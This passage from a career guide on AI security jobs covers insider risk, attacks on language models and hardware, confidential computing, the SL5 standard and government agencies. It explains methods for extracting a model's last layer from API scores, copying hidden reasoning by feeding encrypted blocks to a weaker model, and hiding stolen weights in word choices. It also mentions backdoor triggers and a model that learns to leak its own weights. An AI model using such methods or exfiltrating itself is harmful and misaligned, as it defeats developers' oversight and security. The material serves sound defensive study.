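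Tighter access also slows research, which matters to companies racing each other. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI company leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to AsiaOne. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and its decision to reassign so many engineers suggests it has recently been willing to give up some speed.

### Dissent and the three dismissals

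Staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Several former employees said they were not surprised when the company announced that it had found the recorder. Employees who complain like this are useful to a security team, and they will soon complain less if the company treats criticism as disloyalty.

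In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had accused it of putting corporate interests before safety. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026).

OpenAI has a reasonable case for enforcing such policies whatever an employee's motive. Safety researchers may know about unreleased models and their most dangerous abilities, and a well-meant leak helps a rival or a foreign government just as much as a theft. Excusing people whose views the company found sympathetic would undermine the policy.

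The researchers' case is that rules about sensitive information can cover nearly everything a safety researcher knows, so a researcher may have to break them to support a serious accusation with evidence. The company then investigates its own critics and decides their punishment, and their colleagues learn to keep quiet, whether or not the company intended that.

Both accounts could be true, since people can break a legitimate rule while making a fair complaint. Any judgment of the dismissals would depend on what the researchers disclosed and to whom, whether they had first tried a channel that could have worked, and how OpenAI had treated people who mishandled similar information without criticising the company. If OpenAI had only warned those people, its explanation would be much less convincing.

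Insider-risk staff may have to collect the evidence in such a dispute. A federal statute protects employees who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, and many concerns about AI safety involve nothing illegal. Anyone considering one of these jobs should ask who approves searches of an employee's messages, and whether that person can refuse a request from an executive the employee has criticised.

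## Researchers who combine machine learning and offensive security

An attacker doesn't always need an insider. Developers sell access to their models through an API, an interface that lets other programs send questions and receive answers. A patient customer can learn a good deal about a model from its answers alone. Other attackers tamper with what a model learns, or pick up signals from the chips that run it. Someone who has spent a career breaking into ordinary computer systems may not think of these attacks, because they only work against machine learning models.

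| Attack | What machine learning explains | What security experience adds |
|---|---|---|
| Working out a model's design from its answers | How a model turns its internal state into scores for words | Spotting harmless features of an API that become dangerous together |
| Copying abilities by training on the answers (distillation) | Which answers teach another model the most | Tracing thousands of fake accounts to one operator |
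| Planting triggers in training data | How models pick up rare patterns | Finding where an outsider could alter the data |
| Reading secrets from shared chips | How a model's shape affects timing and memory use | Measuring those signals from a neighbouring program |

Two specialists could share this work, but each would have to know what to ask the other. Planted triggers show the difficulty. A reviewer can look for a backdoor in ordinary software by reading the code, but a poisoned model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way, and the model behaves normally until its trigger appears. Guessing the trigger is impractical because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and testing a million a second would take about 32 years. Researchers instead have to look for traces in the training data or the model's internal activity, and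 also work out who could have added the poisoned data. 80,000 Hours suggests both cleaning data and detecting backdoors as research projects for security people.

### Measuring a secret model from outside

In 2023 OpenAI and Google withheld the sizes of their newest models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that customers could work out part of what the companies were hiding.

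A language model chooses each token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score. It first condenses the text so far into a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden state. The length of that list is the model's hidden width, which often goes with its overall size. The last layer then multiplies the hidden state by a tall matrix, W, with one row for each token:

scores = W × hidden state

If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the hidden width is 2,048, the model computes 100,000 scores from only 2,048 numbers, so the scores cannot all vary independently.

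For example, suppose a model has four words and a hidden width of 2, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1).

| Hidden state | Word A | Word B | Word C | Word D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| (2, 5) | 2 | 5 | 7 | −3 |
| (5, 6) | 5 | 6 | 11 | −1 |

The attacker sees only the scores. But C always equals A plus B, D always equals A minus B, and the last row is the sum of the two above it. No matter how many questions the attacker asks, there will never be more than two independent rows. The number of independent rows is called the rank, and here the hidden width limits it to 2.

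For a real model, the attacker sends more random prompts than the model could plausibly have hidden dimensions, collects the scores and calculates the rank. Rounding errors make the rank hard to determine, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which measures how much the scores vary in each independent direction, and looked for a sudden drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a known width of 2,048, the method gave 2,047. On GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that the model was using only 757 of its dimensions.

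Commercial APIs didn't show every token's score, but some showed the top few and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers could reconstruct the full list by raising different tokens into the top few and correcting for the amount they had added. A good security tester looks for combinations of features like this, but would need to know about the model's last layer to see why all 100,000 scores were worth collecting.

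The researchers extracted the whole last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20 and confirmed that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo cost less than $200, and they estimated that extracting its last layer would cost under $2,000. The copies were accurate except for an unknown change of coordinates, which cannot be determined from the models' answers alone. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how to narrow down that change. The model's final normalisation step puts hidden states on a sphere, so the scores lie on a stretched sphere, and fitting its shape leaves little more than a rotation unknown.

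Extracting the last layer is still a long way from stealing a model. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, that layer has about 131 million numbers (32,000 × 4,096), roughly 2% of the total. The result mattered because no one had extracted precise information of this kind from a commercial language model before.

The researchers told every vulnerable service they knew of about the attack, got OpenAI's approval before taking its models' last layers, and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. Hiding the scores would not be enough by itself, because the researchers also developed a version of the attack that works on services that hide scores but still let customers adjust them.

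They assumed that the attacker sees only the answers. An attacker who can run a program on the same server can also use a side channel, which is information that a machine leaks through how it works, such as the time a calculation takes. Carlini and colleagues cite 2020 work in which such an attacker recovered the sizes of all a model's hidden layers.

### The campaign to copy hidden reasoning

Distillation copies a model's abilities without revealing its weights, so the speed limits and approvals that guard the weights don't stop it. The student model may also learn those abilities without the safeguards, as the Frontier Model Forum warned on behalf of the large developers in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

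Individual requests in a distillation attack look innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* described campaigns totalling 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of under 700 each. One typical prompt asked the model to act as an expert data analyst, as any customer might, and became suspicious only when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations. OpenAI looks for users who score the model's answers or generate large amounts of synthetic data, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*.

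The operators also adapt. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of using a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", switching routes automatically when blocked, and testing the answers for signs of countermeasures.

They most want the model's reasoning, which it writes out before it answers. Providers now hide this reasoning and show customers a summary at most. To avoid storing it themselves, providers send it to the customer encrypted, and the customer's software returns it with the next request. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found that these encrypted blocks were not tied to one conversation, one customer or, in most cases, one model. They could give a strong model's block to a weaker model from the same company and get the weaker one to write out the contents. This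 worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers couldn't see the originals, so they compared the length of their copies with the number of reasoning tokens each company reported, and the two matched closely.

Customers were also at risk, because developers often post records of their AI sessions online without knowing what the encrypted blocks contain. The researchers decoded 315,320 published blocks and found 182 passwords, keys and other credentials.

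Someone had already been using a similar method against OpenAI. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company first saw a small amount of this activity on 1 July 2026. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each, which is too few for a limit on heavy users to catch. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the campaign. OpenAI blamed people working for the Chinese company Moonshot AI for a "core cluster" of the activity but published no evidence, so outsiders cannot judge the accusation.

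OpenAI stressed in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that the operators "did not break our encryption". That is true but not very reassuring, because a model has to read its reasoning to continue a conversation. The encrypted reasoning is therefore only as safe as the most easily tricked model that can decrypt it. A cryptographer could have approved the encryption, and a machine learning researcher could have confirmed that the strongest model refused to reveal its reasoning, without either of them finding this weakness.

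OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened sign-up and fixed the bug that let users move encrypted reasoning between conversations. It reported further progress on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The API now discards protected reasoning if someone edits an earlier message, and automatic filters check for reasoning leaked through the model's use of other software. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 added that OpenAI was banning thousands of coordinated accounts a week, and sometimes tens of thousands.

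The fall to 0.2% is impressive, but it comes from OpenAI's own test, and a real attacker will try things that the test leaves out. Hiding the reasoning also doesn't stop anyone from training on the answers. It still has some value, because OpenAI found that student models trained on the exact reasoning did better at cybersecurity tasks than those trained on summaries.

Academics have tried a different defence. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026) worked on antidistillation, which makes hard-to-detect changes to a model's reasoning so that it is less useful for training. But another team reported discouraging results in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

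Secrecy also harms honest customers. O’Shei objects that they pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong. The complaint is reasonable, and researchers who design these defences have to weigh it, because hiding a model's reasoning from thieves can also hide it from the people supervising the model.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A developer can slow the theft of weights by limiting outbound traffic, but the connection to customers has to stay fast. Letting only text through is a limited defense, because an attacker who has taken over a server that runs the model can hide pieces of the weights in its answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues considered this attack in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). The attacker might, for example, write "big" to send a 1 and "large" to send a 0, and the customer would notice nothing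 odd.

Their defence relies on how models pick words. Suppose a model gives "big" a probability of 60%, "large" 30% and "huge" 10%. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "big" if it is below 0.6, "large" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "huge" otherwise. The software generates this number from a starting value called a seed. The same seed always gives the same numbers, so a separate, trusted server can repeat the calculation. If the seed gives 0.72, the word should be "large", and if an attacker wrote "big" instead to send a 1, the mismatch is evidence of tampering.

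Honest servers sometimes disagree too, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. If the random number is 0.5999, a tiny change in the probabilities could turn "big" into "large", so the checker has to tolerate either. The attacker can still hide data in these close cases. On an open model with 30 billion parameters, the researchers cut the amount an attacker could hide to under 0.5%, with a false alarm rate of at most 1%. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

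Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the checker already has all the words and can process them in parallel. The checker also catches ordinary server faults, which gives a company a commercial reason to install it.

The protection has gaps, though. A patient state could still wait 200 days, although the model might be worth much less by then. The method fails if the attacker also controls the checking server. It also can't help if the model itself has learned to give away its weights, since repeating the calculation would produce the same answer. The researchers tested it on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, which are probably far smaller than a frontier model.

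Someone also has to decide when to raise the alarm. A test with a 1% chance of a false alarm, run daily, will more likely than not give at least one within ten weeks. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) uses statistical methods designed to limit the overall chance of a false alarm, however often someone checks the results.

### From a question to a working defence

Carlini and colleagues tested their idea on open models, where they knew the right answer, before trying it on commercial ones. Companies could then fix the problem by changing a few features. Defences that need new equipment or software take longer and usually involve several organisations.

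Chaver describes the usual route from research to adoption. A policy research organisation such as RAND defines a problem and suggests solutions. A developer or a specialist company then builds something usable, and others buy it or adopt it because a standard recommends it or a law requires it. Her example of a success is software that checks a chip's location. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, was the first to promote the idea publicly. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan later mentioned it, and Nvidia developed it as a feature.

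Output checking is partway along that route. Rinberg and colleagues aimed to help developers move from SL3 to SL4 on RAND's scale of security levels, and they released their code. One of the five authors worked at Anthropic, which may help with adoption, but the paper doesn't say that Anthropic uses the system.

A researcher's employer largely determines which part of this work they do. RAND mostly needs people who can define a problem clearly enough for engineers to solve. Irregular, a start-up, develops security technology to sell. Teams at AI developers can test ideas on the real systems. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, offer technical work and a chance to influence what companies do.

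Universities give researchers more freedom to publish results that embarrass a company. 80,000 Hours recommends joining groups led by people such as Florian Tramèr, one of Carlini's co-authors. Chaver values academics for designing very secure systems, but warns that they aren't always easy to fit into projects meant to produce something companies will use.

### Which skill to learn first

80,000 Hours says it is "much easier to build AI context than to skill up quickly in security". It argues that people can teach themselves the AI concepts they need, whereas learning to think like an attacker takes long practice. This is surely right for most security jobs at an AI developer. An experienced identity engineer can learn in a few days what model weights are and why people want to steal them.

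The advice is less convincing for researchers, because it compares a general understanding of AI with professional skill in security. A security engineer with only "AI context" could understand the attack on the last layer once someone had explained it, but would be unlikely to invent it. Designing the output checker required knowing how models sample words and why two identical chips can give different results for the same calculation. Learning that properly means training models and running experiments, and could easily take a year or more.

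The theft of hidden reasoning gives some support to both sides. Matthew Green, whom the newsletter weijinresearch identifies as a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, showed, largely through ordinary cryptography, that the encrypted blocks worked outside their original conversation. Panfilov's team, most of whom are at machine learning institutes, then found that a weaker model would output a stronger one's hidden reasoning. The security company Snyk helped them.

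A security specialist can probably contribute quickly on flaws in APIs and encryption, but more slowly on poisoned data or anything that depends on a model's internal workings. A machine learning researcher has the opposite problem, because practising attacks on open models at home is legal but teaches little about how criminals buy accounts or how companies respond to break-ins. Chaver lists mid-career security engineers and people with deep experience of machine learning systems among the field's worst shortages, so neither group can easily supply all the recruits.

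Teams can make up for some of this. The three main papers here have 14, 8 and 5 authors, and each was written by people from more than one institution. A person with both skills is most valuable at the start of a project, when somebody has to notice the research question, and in a small organisation that can afford only one such researcher. AI models that are skilled at hacking can already do some of the work of testing an idea.

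Anyone unsure whether they would enjoy this research could try measuring the hidden width of GPT-2 Small. This takes fairly little code, and a security engineer could probably do it in a weekend. The result is 757 rather than the documented 768, and working out why is much closer to the actual job than taking the measurement.

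## Security jobs at cloud providers, data centres and chipmakers

Developers rent much of the hardware that holds their weights. Customers can use Anthropic's Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, so copies of its weights appear to be stored in many of those companies' data centres. Anthropic can require certain controls, but its partners hire the guards, repair the servers and write the software that isolates customers from one another. Google also competes with Anthropic, so some of its security engineers have to protect a rival's model from their own colleagues.

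The table starts with the chip and works upwards. Job titles vary between employers.

| Layer | Who protects it | Failure they try to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and firmware | Hardware and firmware security engineers | A flaw or backdoor in the chip defeats every protection above it |
| Server manufacture and shipping | Supply-chain security and export compliance staff | Someone alters a part on the way, or sends the server to a forbidden buyer |
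| The building | Data-centre security managers and guards | A visitor or technician attaches a device or walks out with a drive |
| Virtualisation | Cloud platform security engineers | One customer's program reads another's memory |
| Key management | Cryptographic engineers | Someone gets the keys and decrypts the stored weights |
| The operator's administrators | Identity engineers, detection and response staff | An employee of the cloud company copies a customer's data |

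### From the chip to the administrator

Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. An attacker who can change it can switch off the chip's other protections, so engineers design chips to reject any firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want this protection to hold even when the attacker fully controls the server around the chip. They also want chipmakers to guard their own design and manufacturing, since a backdoor added there would bypass all the other protections.

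A server contains parts from many companies. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a report for Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research, describes AI supply chains as "globally distributed and increasingly opaque". Supply-chain specialists keep an inventory of suppliers, write security terms into contracts, and check that those terms also bind the suppliers' suppliers. They also inspect parts with X-rays and electrical tests.

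Thiergart and colleagues propose testing a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. If every chip has the same flaw, testing one will reveal it, but a small sample is likely to miss tampering that affects only a few chips. If someone has altered 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, and a 90% chance would require testing more than 2,000. Buyers therefore also need to know who handled the chips in transit.

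The data centre's security manager decides who can enter and what they can bring in or take out. Failed drives need particular care because they may still hold readable data.

A hypervisor is software that divides a physical machine among customers. Frontier developers often rent whole machines, so they don't share them with other customers, but the cloud operator still controls the hardware. Encrypting the model weights protects them from the operator only if the operator can't get the key. A key-management engineer may therefore store keys in tamper-resistant hardware or let the developer keep them outside the cloud.

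Administrators are hard to shut out of customers' data because somebody has to repair the system. Amazon says Nitro, its combination of hardware and software, gives none of its staff, however senior, a way to read that data. NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim.

### How confidential computing shuts out the operator

Encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the machine can then read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this, and works roughly as follows:

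1. As the chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads. Changing a single character of the software changes the fingerprint.
2. The chip signs the fingerprints with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. The signed statement is called an attestation.
3. A separate key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software the developer has approved.
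4. If they match, the key server sends the key that decrypts the weights, locked so that only this chip can open it.
5. The chip blocks the host, the computer it is plugged into, from part of its memory. Only then does it decrypt the weights there.
6. The chip encrypts the model's answers before the host can touch them.

The operator can still cut the power but sees only encrypted data. Thiergart and colleagues insist on the order of the last two steps, because even a brief overlap could let the host read something. Large models also run on many chips, so the chips have to check each other's identity and encrypt the links between them.

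Chipmakers' staff build most of this, and cloud engineers make it work across thousands of machines. The developer should run the key server, because a dishonest operator in control of it could approve its own spying software.

### What the protection doesn't cover

An attestation shows which software is running but doesn't show whether it is safe. A compromised host might also combine several approved operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. To prevent this, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the firmware could allow only approved sequences, or that engineers could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify those. They don't know whether either approach would be practical for training and research.

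Nvidia's current Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the server's main processor for memory isolation and code checking, so a flaw in another company's processor can expose the AI chip. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to control both functions themselves.

They also point out that chipmakers' commercial security promises exclude physical attacks. Academic researchers showed in October 2025 how cheap such attacks had become. One attack, Battering RAM, used a circuit board costing about $50, placed between the processor and its memory, to secretly redirect data. Another, TEE.fail, used equipment costing under $1,000 to watch the traffic to newer memory. The encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys.

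Some of those keys were the ones processors use to sign attestations, which undermines the second step above. A thief could buy a server, extract its signing key at home, and pose as a trustworthy machine. A key server that checks only for a genuine signature would send the thief the key to the weights. The researchers showed that the problem extended to Nvidia's confidential computing, because it relied on the processor's attestation.

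A developer can reduce the danger by keeping a list of the specific chips it trusts and their locations. But someone still has to stop intruders from opening those servers, so the guards and the cryptographers depend on each other. Confidential computing is still useful because an administrator who could otherwise copy the weights remotely has to physically tamper with the machine.

### Did Anthropic's promise cover cloud staff?

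In November 2025, when Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host its models, a critic argued online that Anthropic was breaking its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's ASL-3 standard promised strong protection against attackers including "corporate espionage teams", and the critic reasoned that such teams could exist at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. With an executive's support, a team could alter access logs or redirect a new copy of Claude to a machine of its choice. The team would then have almost unlimited physical access to that machine and, if competent, could extract the weights. Anthropic had published a paper on making this much harder, but the critic thought that most of the paper's measures were not yet standard in data centres.

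The critic argued that a company should follow its written commitments as worded, but did not consider Anthropic reckless or expect a theft soon. The critic put the chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worthwhile in the following year at about 6%.

A senior member of Anthropic's security staff replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections wherever it ran its models, including in the cloud. A second employee argued that the scenario was out of scope because a May 2025 revision had excluded "sophisticated insiders". The critic objected that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff.

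The policy defined sophisticated insiders as people who had, or could request, access to "systems that process model weights". Read literally, this could include many data-centre workers. The second employee, however, had understood it to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves. On that reading, people at partner companies who could reach only the machines were in scope. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against them, but did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

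The critic was right about the wording. Either the exclusion covered far more people than readers would expect, or Anthropic had promised to keep out its partners' technicians. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic could keep them out. Another participant cited Nitro as proof that standing next to a server doesn't give anyone access to its data. That is a good answer to the worry about a lone technician, but it is less convincing against an executive with a hardware team and plenty of time, and TEE.fail had appeared only weeks before. Anthropic understandably gave no technical details, so outsiders cannot check.

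The second employee also thought the policy had probably been too specific, and promised to push for clearer wording. The July 2026 version keeps ASL-3 only as a minimum. This makes a breach harder to prove, because a critic would have to show that one undisclosed set of controls is weaker than another.

### A standard that starts with buildings and chips

The SL5 standard is an attempt to set out what everyone involved, including suppliers, would have to do to keep out the strongest states. Thiergart's task force published a first draft in March 2026, with 43 controls in 10 families, including access control, personnel security and supply-chain risk. Many high-security organisations already use a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards agency, and the draft adds stricter instructions to it.

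SL5 needs far more than the 43 controls. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, because the task force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, says the aim is for American developers to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. They could not do that if they still had to design the chips.

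| Kind of rule | Example from the draft | Why it needs an early start |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | Rooms with continuous walls, floor and ceiling, shielded against escaping radio signals | Builders should put the shielding in during construction |
| Hardware | AI chips that control access to their own memory | Designers must include this before the chip goes to the factory |
| Workforce | Only people with the highest of five clearance levels enter unescorted, always in pairs | The company must first create a vetting system and put enough people through it |

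Some requirements are severe. The racks that process the most sensitive models need shielding that weakens escaping signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. The weights must stay in isolated networks, each inside a single facility, and any transfer too large for the outbound speed limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might rule out training one model across several sites.

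They also doubt that private companies can vet people well enough without government help. Under the draft, a company's own security chief certifies its secure rooms, and they list whether this offers real assurance as an open question.

The draft is meant mainly for a developer whose AI has begun to automate AI research. It requires a network that has no connection to the outside world and serves no public customers. A model under these rules could not run in an ordinary cloud region, as Claude does. Cloud companies would have to offer separate, specially built sites, or developers would need their own.

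In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart said there was no time to bring the whole supply chain to the United States. If she is right, supply-chain staff will have to make foreign parts trustworthy enough through inspection, contracts and supplier selection.

### The affair at Nvidia

Nvidia designs the chips that most frontier developers depend on, which makes its leaders obvious targets for spies. In autumn 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), a businesswoman whom American intelligence agencies suspected of passing information to Beijing. She used to be an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that buys Nvidia's chips.

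China denied the spying allegations. Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or its secrets, though its inquiry was continuing (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO*). Singapore's authorities had earlier investigated Alice Huang in connection with Megaspeed. They found too little evidence of a crime but barred her from returning.

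Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. By 8 December he was chief executive again and had testified to Congress, Gooding (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang Faces Two New Bombshells as Nvidia Scrutiny Grows*. His testimony suggested that he had known little about the possible security problem.

So far there is no public evidence that anyone stole or tampered with a chip design. But the affair shows that insider-risk staff at a supplier may need to investigate the person who runs the company. They can hardly do this if they report only to that person, so they also need to be able to report to the board.

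In a separate case, a federal indictment alleges that Shuwei Shao, who heads a Chinese electronics company and works with Megaspeed, conspired to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026). Prosecutors have charged two other people in the case. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was no evidence of illegal exports, and has since promised to cooperate with the American government.

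Export compliance staff try to catch such schemes by checking who is really buying the servers and whether they arrive. This protects model weights only indirectly, because someone who steals a model still needs chips to run it.

A supplier's lawyers can complicate an investigation. *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that Nvidia's general counsel called a senior Commerce Department official in 2025 to ask about Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. Afterwards, the department's export-control staff reportedly faced limits on their Megaspeed inquiry and had to send requests to Nvidia through that official.

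### Several customers, less say over models

A firmware engineer at a chipmaker can protect every developer that buys the chip. This is one reason to prefer a job at a supplier, but suppliers are also large companies, where one person's share of the work may be tiny.

The invented figures used earlier for a developer's security team gave a new hire an effect of 0.2 percentage points on the risk of theft. Suppose instead that a chipmaker has 500 security staff, whose work reduces the same 40% risk by a tenth at each of four developers. An average member accounts for 0.2% of this:

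0.40 × 0.10 × 0.002 × 4 = 0.00032

That is about 0.03 percentage points across all four developers, roughly a sixth of the effect of the job at a single developer. Having several customers matters only if the person can change what they all receive. If one engineer gets a missing feature into the chip and accounts for 5% of the reduction, for example, the total rises to 0.8 points, four times the effect of the developer job.

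Supplier staff have no say in whether a developer trains a dangerous model or releases it. Their work protects careless developers as well as careful ones, and a customer may leave a security feature off because it slows the chip. But these jobs suit people who don't want to work for a frontier developer. Chips that can prove what software they are running might also help governments check compliance with an AI treaty, which Chaver lists as a neglected problem.

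Thiergart advised people to join developers' security teams if they could, because those teams will have to deploy the controls. This is good advice for most security engineers, but it fits hardware specialists less well, since she and her colleagues later warned that customers who wait until a chip is finished can no longer influence it. The acknowledgements in their draft name 19 people, including security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody from Nvidia, Amazon or Microsoft. The list was unfinished and left out anyone who preferred not to appear, so those companies may have contributed. Still, somebody inside them has to argue for the security features before the designs are final, and a chip security engineer is much better placed to do that at Nvidia than at Anthropic.

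## Government security and intelligence jobs

Some of the work of protecting AI requires legal powers that developers and their suppliers don't have. A company can record what happens on its own network, but it can't intercept a foreign spy's messages, search a suspect's home or charge anyone with a crime. The table shows who does this work in the United States and Britain.

| Task | United States | Britain |
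|---|---|---|
| Collecting intelligence on attackers | National Security Agency (NSA), CIA | GCHQ, MI6 |
| Warning and advising targets | NSA's AI Security Center, FBI, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | National Cyber Security Centre, MI5 |
| Investigating and prosecuting spies | FBI, Department of Justice | MI5, police, Crown Prosecution Service |
| Clearing people to see secrets | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, some intelligence agencies | UK Security Vetting, the intelligence agencies |
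| Testing models and writing standards | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), NSA, national laboratories | AI Security Institute, National Cyber Security Centre |

These tasks depend on one another. If an analyst learns that a foreign service plans to approach a particular researcher, someone has to decide how much to tell the researcher's employer. A vague warning gives the company little to act on, but a detailed one may reveal how the agency found out. Agencies can say more to company staff who hold a security clearance.

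Public warnings reach more people but must omit secret information. The September advisory on distillation covered attempts to copy Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In December the NSA said that foreign intelligence services were targeting AI companies' "models, research, and people", as Lotz (2026) reported in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*.

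### The American agencies

The NSA spies on foreign communications and defends the government's most sensitive networks. It set up its AI Security Center in 2023, after an internal study highlighted the need to secure AI models from theft and sabotage, according to SecurityWeek. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed the center to work with willing companies on red-team exercises, staff vetting, stronger data centers and research the companies could not do alone, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. Help with vetting could matter a lot, because Thiergart's task force doubted that companies could screen people well enough for SL5 by themselves.

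The NSA's director also decides which AI models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Deputy director Tim Kosiba has said the agency wants access to "all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The NSA has reportedly been using a version of Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

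The NSA's advice is valuable because the agency exploits other people's weaknesses, so its staff know how a state would attack. For the same reason, a developer might reasonably hesitate to reveal its own weaknesses to the agency.

The FBI investigates hacking and foreign spying, and its agents arrested Alfozan after OpenAI referred the hidden recorder to them.

CAISSI, part of NIST in the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until this autumn. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests of dangerous capabilities, looks for backdoors in foreign models and helps write security guidance. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed protecting American AI from adversaries among its priorities.

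That is a lot of work for a small organisation. It had slightly more than 20 staff in late 2025 and has a budget of $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The whole budget would pay for about 26 people at $381,000 each, the average advertised salary for security jobs at Anthropic. The organisation can borrow some expertise through a taskforce that had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

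The Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories employ many scientists and have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which work on nuclear weapons, also have classified facilities. Under NSPM-11, the department is to help commission high-security computing centres, so engineers who want to build the isolated systems that SL5 requires may find work there. Contractors run nearly all the laboratories, so the laboratories have more freedom to set pay than an ordinary federal agency does.

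CISA defends civilian government networks and advises the companies that run critical infrastructure. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* that by June 2026 the agency had lost about a third of its staff in a year but was preparing to hire hundreds of people. Most of its work protects other systems from AI-assisted attacks, so working there is a less direct way to protect model weights.

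### Britain's institute and its spies

Britain's AI Security Institute mainly tests advanced models and researches their risks. The Associated Press reported that the institute's US counterpart, CAISI, has a budget about one-eighth as large, which implies roughly $80 million a year for the British institute. Britain spends far more on its public testing institute even though most of the leading developers are in the United States.

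The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It advises organisations on defending their networks and helps them deal with serious attacks. MI5 investigates foreign spies and, through its National Protective Security Authority, advises companies on screening staff and securing buildings. Britain has a frontier AI developer for these agencies to protect, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

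### Posts that protect AI, and posts that don't

Government job adverts use "AI security" for several kinds of work, so applicants who want to prevent model theft should read the duties carefully.

| Purpose | Example | What the staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting AI | NSA's AI Security Center | Help developers find weaknesses, vet staff and strengthen data centres |
| Testing AI | AI Security Institute's cyber and autonomous systems team | Build simulated networks and measure how well models break into them |
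| Using AI for defence | Alan Turing Institute's defence and national security team | Build AI agents that fix weaknesses in old industrial control systems |

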